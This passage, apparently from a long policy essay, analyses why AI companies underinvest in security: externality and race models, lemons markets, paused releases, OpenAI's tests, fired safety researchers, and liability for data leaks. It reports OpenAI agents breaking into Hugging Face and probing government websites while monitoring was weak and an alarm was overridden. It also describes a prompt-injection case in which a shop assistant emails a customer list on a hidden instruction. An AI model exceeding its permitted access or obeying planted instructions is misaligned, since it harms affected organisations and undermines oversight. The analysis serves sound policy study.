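| Delay | $0 | $10 million |
| Breach, to the firm | $6 million | $1.5 million |
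| Total for the firm | $6 million | $11.5 million |
| Breach, to other people | $18 million | $4.5 million |
| Total for everyone | $24 million | $16 million |

Waiting would save the firm $4.5 million in breach losses, but the delay would cost it $10 million, so it launches. Waiting would save society $18 million in breach losses, for a net gain of $8 million. The firm ignores most of the benefit because the harm to others is an externality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The harm from a leaked address can be all three. A fraudulent call may come a year later, and the victim cannot tell which company lost the data.

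If the firm had to pay for all the harm, it would face the costs in the table's last row and would wait, so full liability solves the problem when there is only one firm.

### A rival that will not wait

In this example, the firm now has an identical rival, and each firm must pay for all the harm its own product causes. If one launches while the other waits, the one that launches takes $10 million of business from the other.

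| Expected cost | Rival launches | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm launches | Firm $24 million, rival $24 million | Firm $14 million, rival $26 million |
| Firm waits | Firm $26 million, rival $14 million | Firm $16 million, rival $16 million |

Launching saves the firm $2 million whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both launch and each expects to pay $24 million. If both had waited, each would have expected to pay $16 million. Neither firm can make the other wait, but a rule that makes both wait saves each $8 million.

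Full liability fails here because it makes a firm count the harm to victims but not the harm to its rival. The $10 million only moves from one firm to the other, so society gains nothing, yet each firm will take extra risks to get it. If launching first won only $5 million of business, two fully liable firms would both wait even without a rule.

A company may therefore ask for regulation out of self-interest. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, dean of the University of Chicago's public policy school, suggests in an article by UChicago Harris (2026) that common constraints appeal to AI companies because they reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. In this example, whether the firms would favour the rule depends on their liability. If they paid only for their own losses, launching together would cost each $6 million and waiting together $11.5 million, so both would oppose it. They would favour it only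 if each had to bear more than about $67 million of the $120 million cost of a breach.

### Security that buyers cannot see

A careful firm could recover the cost of waiting if customers paid more for a safer product. But customers, like the diners in Shavell's restaurant example, often cannot tell which product is safer, so the firm may not recover that cost. Anderson's 2001 essay *Why Information Security is Hard* uses the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons" to explain this.

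In a hypothetical market, there are 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which cars are good. A buyer who expects even odds will offer $2,000. The owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so only bad cars are left. Buyers notice, and the price falls to $1,000. Nobody sells a good car, although plenty of buyers would have paid for one if they could have recognised it.

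An online shop choosing between two chatbots can't easily tell which is more secure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this problem among the largest developers, where careless companies can spend less on safety than careful ones and still make similar claims.

The usual remedy is independent evaluation, but Anderson warns that it can fail when the vendor pays. Under an early American scheme, the government tested the products it would rely on. Under a later international scheme, the Common Criteria, vendors paid for the evaluation and could shop around for the evaluator who asked the fewest questions. Anderson was involved in about half a dozen disputes over such evaluations, and the scheme did not work satisfactorily in any of them. The auditors promised in the White House accord will have the same conflict of interest.

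Anderson also explains why vendors hurry. Many software products become more useful as more people adopt them, and switching is expensive for customers, so an early leader can keep the market for years. That makes it rational for vendors to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". This probably applies to some parts of the AI market more than others. The shop might replace the model behind its chatbot in a week, but a bank that has built a hundred agents with one supplier's tools could need a year.

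The comparison with used cars assumes that sellers know the quality of what they sell. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) argues that sellers of security know as little as their buyers. It cites a survey in which nearly every company rated its security controls equally effective, although the number and cost of incidents varied widely. The post acknowledges that the survey doesn't settle the matter, but the objection is somewhat persuasive for AI, because a developer cannot know how its model will respond to an attack that nobody has tried.

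Even partial information can help buyers. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), people could delegate decisions to AI systems of varying quality in a simulated market. Without any information about the systems, participants used AI too little when most systems were good and too much when many were bad. Showing them each system's accuracy, one of two measures of quality, improved their choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. Participants who saw both measures avoided the bad systems, but still delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. Security is harder to label than accuracy because a weakness may cause no trouble until somebody attacks.

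### Systems that fail at their weakest point

Companies that share a system can underinvest in security even when they are not competitors. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* compares shared security to the defence of a walled city. If the wall's strength depends on everyone's combined work, the person with the most to gain per unit of cost does all of it and the rest do nothing. If attackers can enter at the lowest point, the person with the least to gain per unit of cost determines how safe the city is, because nobody benefits from building higher than that person does.

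Suppose the shop, its courier company and its accounting software vendor all hold the same customer list, so a thief needs to break into only one of them. A leak would cost the shop and the courier $200,000 each but the vendor only $50,000. The companies can adopt up to two levels of protection. Each level costs $10,000 a year per company and works only if all three adopt it. The first level cuts the yearly chance of a leak by 30 percentage points and the second by another 15.

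The vendor buys the first level, which saves it $15,000, but not the second, which would save it only $7,500. The shop and the courier would gain $30,000 each from the second level, but they don't buy it either, because the thief would go through the vendor. Together, the three companies go without $67,500 of protection that would have cost $30,000.

In a small group this is fairly easy to fix. The shop could pay the vendor the missing $2,500 or make the second level a condition of its contract. Fixing it becomes harder as the group grows, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds care expensive, and the others may not know who that is. Varian also shows that strict liability generally fails to produce the right level of care in this case. A negligence rule can, because it sets a standard that every member has to meet.

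Underinvestment is not inevitable even here. If all members have the same costs and the same amount to lose, the best outcome they can reach by acting separately is also the best for the group. But they can still get stuck at a lower level of investment if each expects the others to be careless.

The delivery-note attack was different because the model developer, the software firm and the shop could each have stopped it alone. Varian calls this a "best shot" case. One good defence is enough, but everyone may leave it to someone else.

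### A race with one winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, study a more extreme contest, in which teams race to build the first AI and only the winner gets to use it. Their subject is safety precautions in general, but the reasoning also applies to security work that slows a team down. The model has four variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than risk-taking.
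- *s* is the level of precautions a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 to 1. At 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking more precautions lowers a team's score. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 in a disaster.

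When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its precautions by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of an equally careful rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, the cut only makes a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = µ/(*en*), and if µ is at least *en*, every team takes full precautions. Teams therefore take fewer precautions as the number of teams (*n*) or the enmity between them (*e*) grows, and more as skill becomes more important (µ).

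Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
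| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing how close rivals are makes the race more dangerous, because a leader who learns that a rival is close behind has more reason to cut precautions than one who doesn't know.

There are exceptions. When skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for every team to know every other team's capability than for each to know only its own. Having more teams can also be safer when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

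In the model, each unit of precaution reduces a team's speed by one unit. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) bases a race to the bottom on a weaker assumption, that money spent on precautions adds less to speed than the same money spent elsewhere. Even this assumption may not hold for all security work. Protecting model weights keeps rivals from stealing them and catching up, so a race could lead a developer to spend more on that protection.

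### Later models that change the conclusion

Some later models lead to different advice about whether rivals should know each other's capabilities. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so the more capable team usually wins but not always. Rivals who learn each other's capabilities may find that they are close and cut precautions, or that they are far apart and feel less pressure to cut them. The second effect is stronger unless a small lead nearly guarantees victory, so most of the modelled races are safer when capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own.

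Others find that the danger itself can restrain companies. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that see each other's progress and can change speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge. If the risk is low, the firms can only end up racing. At intermediate risk they may race or hold back, and at high risk racing is no longer stable, even without government intervention.

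The two launching firms above could hold back for a related reason if they faced the same choice at every new release. A firm that stopped waiting would gain $2 million once. If its rival then stopped waiting too, the first firm would lose $8 million at each later release, so even a fairly impatient firm would keep waiting. This works only if the rival notices, and Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint becomes harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them. That is an argument for developers being open about what they have built internally.

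People may not respond to danger as these firms do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Falling behind pushed people towards unsafe choices, but the planned comparison between levels of risk did not confirm the expected difference. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because the participants were not companies with lawyers and shareholders.

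Two other models from 2026 support the original worry. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that as the number of firms grows, the industry puts more of its resources into speed and fewer into safety. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect winning to do them more harm than good, because each would suffer from a rival's disaster anyway. Below that number, giving firms more resources can make the outcome safer, because they spend some of them on safety.

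Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates harm to others from business taken from rivals, the two forces in the launch example. With three labs, a racing lab delays another month only if doing so removes 33 times as much danger as a common rule would require. About nine-tenths of that requirement comes from the contest for the prize. The figures are illustrative, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at an assumed speed, which partly builds in the result. The comparison between slowing one lab and slowing all of them is more useful for policy. If a single lab slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less safety than if the same limit applied to everyone. Immediate publication of every discovery would remove both forces, since no lab could get ahead and each would bear the full danger of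 its own research. But in practice, companies publish late and selectively, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

### The case that companies invest enough

Competition can also increase security. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. Accidents cost those businesses money, so one that makes its product safer has lower costs and can take sales from the others. In the model, the businesses invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profits.

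The model's developer, however, may invest too little in safety, because its fees capture only part of what that work is worth to customers. Tsoy's results therefore support leaving deploying businesses alone more strongly than leaving model developers alone. They also apply only to everyday errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, and they assume that these errors hurt the business itself.

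Companies also have reputations to protect. One expert surveyed by Saeri and colleagues expected developers to want to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island", after the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania, because of the backlash from regulators and the public. The same expert suggested that developers could set up a jointly owned insurance company and use it to set minimum standards and police one another. They might need something like this because a backlash would hit careful developers too. A company that causes a disaster bears only part of the damage to the industry's reputation, which is another externality.

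Delaying a launch can also harm users. If users would lose $9 million by waiting for the firm's agent, on top of the firm's $10 million, the delay costs $19 million and prevents only $18 million of harm, so the firm would be right to launch. This matters most for products that defenders use, since a hospital waiting for a tool that finds software flaws stays exposed in the meantime. Similarly, in Gan's model, slowing down helps only if people use the time to learn how to make AI safer. Otherwise, it prolongs the period of danger.

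A company can also spend too much on security. If the delay cut the risk of a breach from 20% to 15%, it would cost $10 million and prevent $6 million of harm. Returns on further spending usually fall too. Under one version of Tsoy's formula, a developer must quadruple its safety training data to halve the avoidable accident costs, and quadruple it again to halve them again. A larger budget doesn't prove greater care either. Anderson reports that American banks once spent less than European banks on protecting cash machines but suffered much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

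A rule that makes every firm wait may benefit established firms. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect those firms' profits. In the launch example, a new competitor with a safer product would also have to wait, unless the rule depended on test results rather than a date.

### When each side is right

The disagreement comes down to two comparisons:

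- A firm waits if the reduction in risk, multiplied by the harm *it would pay for*, exceeds the cost of the delay plus the business it would lose by waiting.
- Waiting is better overall if the reduction in risk, multiplied by *all* the harm, exceeds the cost of the delay plus what users and defenders lose.

Companies underinvest in security when most of the harm from a failure falls on others, or when launching first wins a lot of business. Both are more likely when failures are rare, severe and impossible to trace, and when buyers cannot compare products and an early lead lasts. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about frontier AI. It finds that a race for market share could distort how much care developers take to prevent catastrophes, but it finds far less evidence of distortion for frequent, minor accidents.

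Companies are more likely to invest enough in security when failures are frequent and visible and hurt their own customers, who can then leave. Waiting may even gain them business if customers prefer a product that arrives later and works. Companies can also invest too much, if a rule or fear of bad publicity makes them delay a product when the delay would do its users more harm than it prevents.

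## What companies have done when speed and security conflicted

Companies' behavior in 2025 and 2026 is a rough test of the economists' prediction that they will neglect security when speed is profitable. It also tests their ethical integrity, which here means telling customers and authorities the truth about weaknesses they know of, keeping promises that have become expensive, and letting staff object without risking their jobs. A company may meet some of these standards and not others.

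### Delays and restricted releases

In 2026 three leading developers held something back for the sake of safety or security.

| Developer | What it held back | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | General release of Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability | Selected organisations used it to secure their software. A model of the same class went on general release in June |
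| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models, and release of GPT-6.1 Astra | A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by mid-November |
| Moonshot, October | Cyberattack material in the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro | The company published the model's weights in November |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model, by at least six weeks | Training is due to begin in January 2027 |

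Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, which gave defenders about two months to find and repair flaws before a comparable model reached the public. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its gain in finding them was unclear. The restriction presumably cost Anthropic sales, but it also advertised the model, because the claim that a product is too capable to sell impresses buyers.

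According to The Next Web, Moonshot's decision to remove cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one was still far more capable of hacking, for both customers and criminals. But because Moonshot publishes its weights, the training data is one of the few places where it can reduce misuse. The removal does not seem to have hurt the product much, since in early December the model led the open-weight models on one independent index.

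OpenAI acted after its agents had caused trouble. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause training. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again on 25 September and announced three days later that it would withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. By then it had disclosed that its agents had broken into or probed American and Australian government websites. Stopping after such incidents is partly an emergency response, so it is weaker evidence of a company's priorities than stopping beforehand would be.

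Anthropic's November delay is the better test, because Dario Amodei says that no incident prompted it. The company postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, by six weeks. It did so mainly to protect the new model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows human intentions and values. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to security, monitoring and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. Those transfers may slow Anthropic more than the six-week delay does.

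Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the nonprofit AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks his group's model slightly underestimates the effect. He expects more from the 14-day wait that Anthropic has also promised before it uses each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. He estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher. He had compared Amodei's earlier proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in fog near a precipice, and in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) he corrects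 the lower speed to 85 km/h.

These estimates measure how much later dangerous AI arrives, but delay was only part of the purpose. If the six weeks are spent protecting weights that would otherwise have been easy to steal, they are useful even if the model arrives only days later. Only Anthropic and the evaluators it has given access can check whether the time is spent that way.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, but one morning's trading is poor evidence that investors reward caution. Nolan mentions rumours that weekend of a breakthrough at Anthropic in defeating encryption, which may also have moved the price. The company could also afford to wait, because it had raised $81 billion less than two weeks earlier in the largest initial public offering on record, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model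 over safety concerns*.

### Tests and releases that went ahead

The best-documented case of a company putting speed before security is OpenAI's handling of the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Months before the break-in, two employees emailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). A Chinese summary of the story by 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, says that the newspaper had seen the emails and that the two employees said no extra controls followed.

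The emails matter because they record the reason before anyone knew how the tests would end. They don't prove that better monitoring would have prevented the break-in, since a monitor raised an alarm in June and staff let the test continue. But telling staff that tests must stay on schedule in effect tells them to continue a test despite an alarm.

杨 also reports that outside researchers had found ways to read OpenAI employees' internal messages, its source code and ChatGPT users' chat logs, and that OpenAI at first paid their reports little attention. A company spokesman replied that OpenAI takes every report seriously and acts on flaws promptly, but accepted that it needs to improve faster. Dated correspondence with the researchers could settle the conflict over how quickly OpenAI responded.

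In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had begun giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models, down from several months. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work more efficient. That may be true of tests a machine can run, but it hardly applies to people trying to think of attacks nobody has tried.

Other companies have loosened or failed to keep promises that became inconvenient. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, about three weeks before it published the model's safety documentation. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking a transparency commitment it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google said it was honouring its commitments and had released the March version as an experiment.

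On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed its safety policy so that the protection required for its next class of models no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as employees with lasting access to the systems that handle model weights. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic had promised the White House in 2023 that it would protect unreleased weights against insiders. The timing of the change makes it hard to tell whether the company was correcting an unrealistic requirement, which can be sensible, or exempting its new model from a realistic one.

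In February 2026 TIME reported that Anthropic had given up a larger promise from 2023, not to train a model unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. The November delay looks much like what the old promise would have required, but Anthropic now decides each time whether to wait, so customers and rivals cannot count on a delay. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz similarly complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, and at other times doesn't.

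### Why nobody can count the cases

Counting these cases would not show whether companies usually choose security or speed. Companies announce restraint and keep quiet about shortcuts, so the public sees most of the restraint and few of the shortcuts. Suppose, with invented figures, that companies faced 100 hard choices, delayed the launch in 20 and rushed it in 80. If all 20 delays but only five of the rushed launches became public, an outsider would know of 25 cases and think that companies had chosen security 80% of the time, when they had done so 20% of the time.

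The public record can also make companies look worse than they are. Journalists look harder for scandal than for diligence, and they rarely report that a firm quietly delayed a launch by two days to fix a flaw. OpenAI's record looks worse than its rivals' partly because it has reviewed and published so many of its agents' failures.

A company can sincerely announce restraint and still benefit from doing so. When Anthropic proposed a global mechanism for slowing AI development, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* that he did not think it was "a genuine call to slow down". He concluded from Amodei's writing that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Anthropic's later delay is some evidence against his view, though not much by Lifland's estimate.

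The known cases still follow a pattern the theory would predict. Companies showed restraint in decisions everybody could see, such as whether to release a famous model, and took shortcuts where customers had no way to check, such as in how closely OpenAI watched a test.

### What businesses say in surveys

Surveys can reach companies that never make the news, and they cover the deployers missing from the cases above. The most useful is the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook*, produced with the consultancy Accenture. It asks whether an organisation has a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them. The share answering yes rose from 37% in the 2025 edition to 64% in the 2026 edition, which surveyed 804 business and security leaders in 92 countries.

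That is a large improvement if it is real, but different people answered each year. Organisations that have a process may also skip it when a sales team wants a tool quickly. Even if the figures are accurate, about a third of organisations had no such process. The Forum's respondents also come disproportionately from organisations that take part in its work or employ a security chief, so a six-person online shop is probably less likely to have a process than the figures suggest.

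IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, based on research by the Ponemon Institute, covered 600 organisations that had suffered a breach between March 2024 and February 2025. Of these, 63% had no AI governance policy or were still writing one. Thirteen per cent reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those lacked proper access controls on their AI systems.

The last figure is based on about 78 organisations and has no comparison group. If 97% of the organisations without an AI breach also lacked those controls, the lack of controls would not help explain the breaches. IBM also sells security products, so it benefits when customers find such numbers alarming.

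In a 2025 survey of more than 1,500 security managers and developers, 81% said that their organisation knowingly shipped vulnerable code. Checkmarx, which commissioned the survey, sells tools for finding such code. The question also doesn't distinguish a trivial flaw, which a sensible firm might release and repair later, from one that exposes the customer database. Such surveys are evidence that deploying before review is common, but they barely measure how much harm it does.

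### The JPMorgan Chase letter

A big enough customer can press its suppliers to put security first. In April 2025 Patrick Opet, the security chief of JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, published an open letter to the bank's software suppliers. He wrote that fierce competition had led them to put new features ahead of security, and that their rushed releases repeatedly gave attackers openings. He asked them to build security in or turn it on by default, and to show continuously that their controls work instead of relying on a yearly compliance check, as many had.

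Opet was mostly concerned with online software, but one of his examples was an AI service that arranges meetings by connecting directly to a company's email. The connection depends on an access token, a digital key that the customer issues once and the supplier keeps. A thief who breaks into the supplier can use the token to enter the customer's systems without having to attack them. Opet added that, over the previous three years, incidents at suppliers had forced the bank to cut off some suppliers.

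Four months later, in an incident very much like this, attackers stole access tokens belonging to Drift, a chatbot product from the software firm Salesloft, and used them to copy data from customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores sales records. Google's investigators estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected, including several security companies. In September 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published a framework of security features that online software should offer its customers.

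It is harder to say whether any supplier delayed a release because of the letter. Opet named no supplier that the bank would drop and set no deadline, and a supplier that changed its schedule would have little reason to say so. He urged other customers to refuse risky connections until suppliers offered something safer. JPMorgan Chase spends about $18 billion a year on technology and can expect a supplier to respond if it refuses, but the online shop's supplier might not notice a refusal.

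### Staff who object

Employees are often the first to see a conflict between speed and security, and some have suffered for objecting. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the researchers say that OpenAI punished them for putting safety first or for working with outsiders. Korbak, the technical contact for the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, says OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or put anything in writing. Balesni says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and denies having shared its intellectual property. Wang's stated offence was reading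 an executive's email. She says an earlier task had required access to the inbox and she had been unable to get the IT department to remove that access.

OpenAI says an investigation found that all three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It told NPR that each had done so more than once and that the violations went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader endorsed the recommendations in the researchers' letter and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". Chan (2026) notes in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company's public statement was no more specific about the reasons for the firings.

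Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have a genuine rule about confidential material and enforce it mainly against people who annoy it. Knowing whether OpenAI had dismissed other staff for similar breaches would help settle the question, but nothing public shows that. One of Balesni's fears was that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut off METR, but in November it named METR as one of its embedded assessors. Whatever OpenAI's reasons, an employee deciding whether to answer an evaluator's question frankly now has to think about what happened to Korbak.

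When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which backed down after press coverage. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts both cases and points out that almost nobody can prove retaliation in a case like hers.

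American law offers such employees limited help. There is no single federal whistleblower law, and most state laws protect people who report a *violation of law*. Poor monitoring of a hacking test may be reckless without being illegal. The main rules and proposals differ on how serious the danger must be and who may report it:

| Law or proposal | Whom it protects | What they may report |
|---|---|---|
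| Federal Whistleblower Protection Act | Government employees | Violations of law, and "substantial and specific" dangers to the public |
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks | Breaches of SB 53, and dangers that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed in 2025) | AI companies' employees | Violations of law, and "substantial and specific" dangers to public health, public safety or national security |
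| Amendment to the annual defence bill (proposed in June 2026) | The same, plus contractors | Nearly the same |

Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to California's law narrowed who qualifies for protection. An engineer who trains models and notices that the monitoring is switched off may not be covered, because managing safety risks is not part of the engineer's job. The two OpenAI employees who emailed their executives might not have met the law's other condition, since they were warning about weak monitoring and could not have known how much it would matter.

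Korbak's situation shows another gap in SB 53, which protects reports to the authorities and to people inside the company with the power to act, but not reports to outside evaluators such as METR. As developers bring in more of these evaluators, more employees will have a duty to talk to them but no protection under SB 53 for giving them a warning. Legislators could easily add approved evaluators to the list of protected recipients, and companies could still forbid staff from handing over model weights or customers' data.

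### Why companies find it hard to slow down together

Many employees of AI companies want a slower pace but don't believe any one company can set it. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which they described each company and country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools for slowing down together. According to Fudan University's summary of another report, one laboratory stopping by itself would achieve little. That report proposes a pause, with verification, that would bind well-funded laboratories in several countries at once.

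Much of the difficulty is verification, because outsiders can see that a company has not released a model but not whether it is still training it. After an earlier slowdown at Anthropic, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Anthropic's six-week slowdown is not predictable, and so far rivals cannot confirm it.

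Amodei thinks competition can also improve companies' practices (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He says that when someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that after a few such messages those companies take an interest in the practice. This is plausible in an industry where a few hundred researchers are worth enormous sums, but it works only for practices that applicants have heard of. Mowshowitz adds that applicants may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

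The law makes it harder for AI companies to agree to slow down. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down and promised embedded access for outside evaluators. Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would match the promise. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay without making similar commitments. Within a week, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had filed a proposed class action accusing the four companies of illegally coordinating a slowdown.

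American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade, and an agreement to improve products more slowly could well break that law. Good intentions are a weak defence, as engineers found in 1978 when the Supreme Court struck down a professional rule that stopped them from competing on price. They argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that they could not justify the restraint by claiming that competition itself was unsafe.

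The subscribers still have to prove that the companies agreed. Competitors may lawfully do the same thing if each decides independently, and executives who praise an essay in public have not necessarily agreed to anything. The promise that Altman matched concerned access for evaluators, which doesn't by itself give a subscriber a worse chatbot. The claim looks weakest against Google and SpaceXAI, whose leaders promised nothing. It would be stronger if private messages showed the companies settling how long each would wait.

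The companies have responded differently to the legal risk. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. OpenAI paused its training a week after the suit, so the suit evidently did not deter it from slowing down on its own. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption. Most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators on what companies may discuss.

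Guidance would probably be enough for sharing information about attacks or agreeing on how to test a model. It is less likely to cover a joint promise to postpone training, which is the main subject of the employees' statement and the race models. Companies are allowed to lobby together for a law that slows all of them, and obeying such a law is not a conspiracy. Amodei now asks for a law that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. He describes Anthropic's own steps in the meantime as "voluntary and unilateral", wording that presumably also helps the company avoid accusations of illegal coordination.

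## Who pays for damage today, and whether liability changes conduct

Until a law like the one Amodei wants exists, an AI company that skips a precaution mostly risks its reputation and having to pay for the damage. After a data leak at a small business, the model's developer will usually pay close to nothing.

Suppose the online shop's staff assistant follows a hidden instruction and emails the list of all 20,000 customers to a stranger. In this invented example, fraud and wasted time cost the customers an average of $10 each, or $200,000 in total. The shop spends $70,000 on investigators, lawyers and letters to customers, and loses $20,000 in sales.

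### The customers' claim on the shop

Customers in the EU have a fairly strong claim under data protection law. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a business has to prove its security was adequate, and that a criminal's involvement does not automatically excuse it. A well-founded fear that somebody will misuse the data can also count as damage. In a 2024 case about Facebook, Germany's highest civil court suggested that about €100 might be appropriate compensation for losing control of personal data. If all 20,000 customers claimed that much, the shop would owe €2 million and would probably go bankrupt. But few people sue over €100 unless a consumer group or a law firm combines their claims.

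American customers have a weaker claim. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a risk of future harm alone is not enough to win damages in federal court. California lets people claim a fixed sum after some breaches without proving a loss, but only if the breach exposed data such as passwords or Social Security numbers, not just names and home addresses. Most of these customers would therefore bear their own losses.

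### The shop's claim on its suppliers

The shop bought the assistant from the small software firm, so it has to claim against that firm. If the shop pays $6,000 a year and the contract limits liability to a year's fees, as many software contracts do, the shop can recover at most $6,000. The firm could then try to recover that money from the model's developer.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and the May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement leave it little to claim:

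| | Anthropic | OpenAI, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | None; the service comes "as is" | The service will broadly match its documentation; otherwise "as is" |
| Most the developer pays | The customer's fees for the past 12 months | The same, but with no limit for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Indirect losses, such as lost profits | Excluded | Excluded, with exceptions that include breaches of OpenAI's own security measures |
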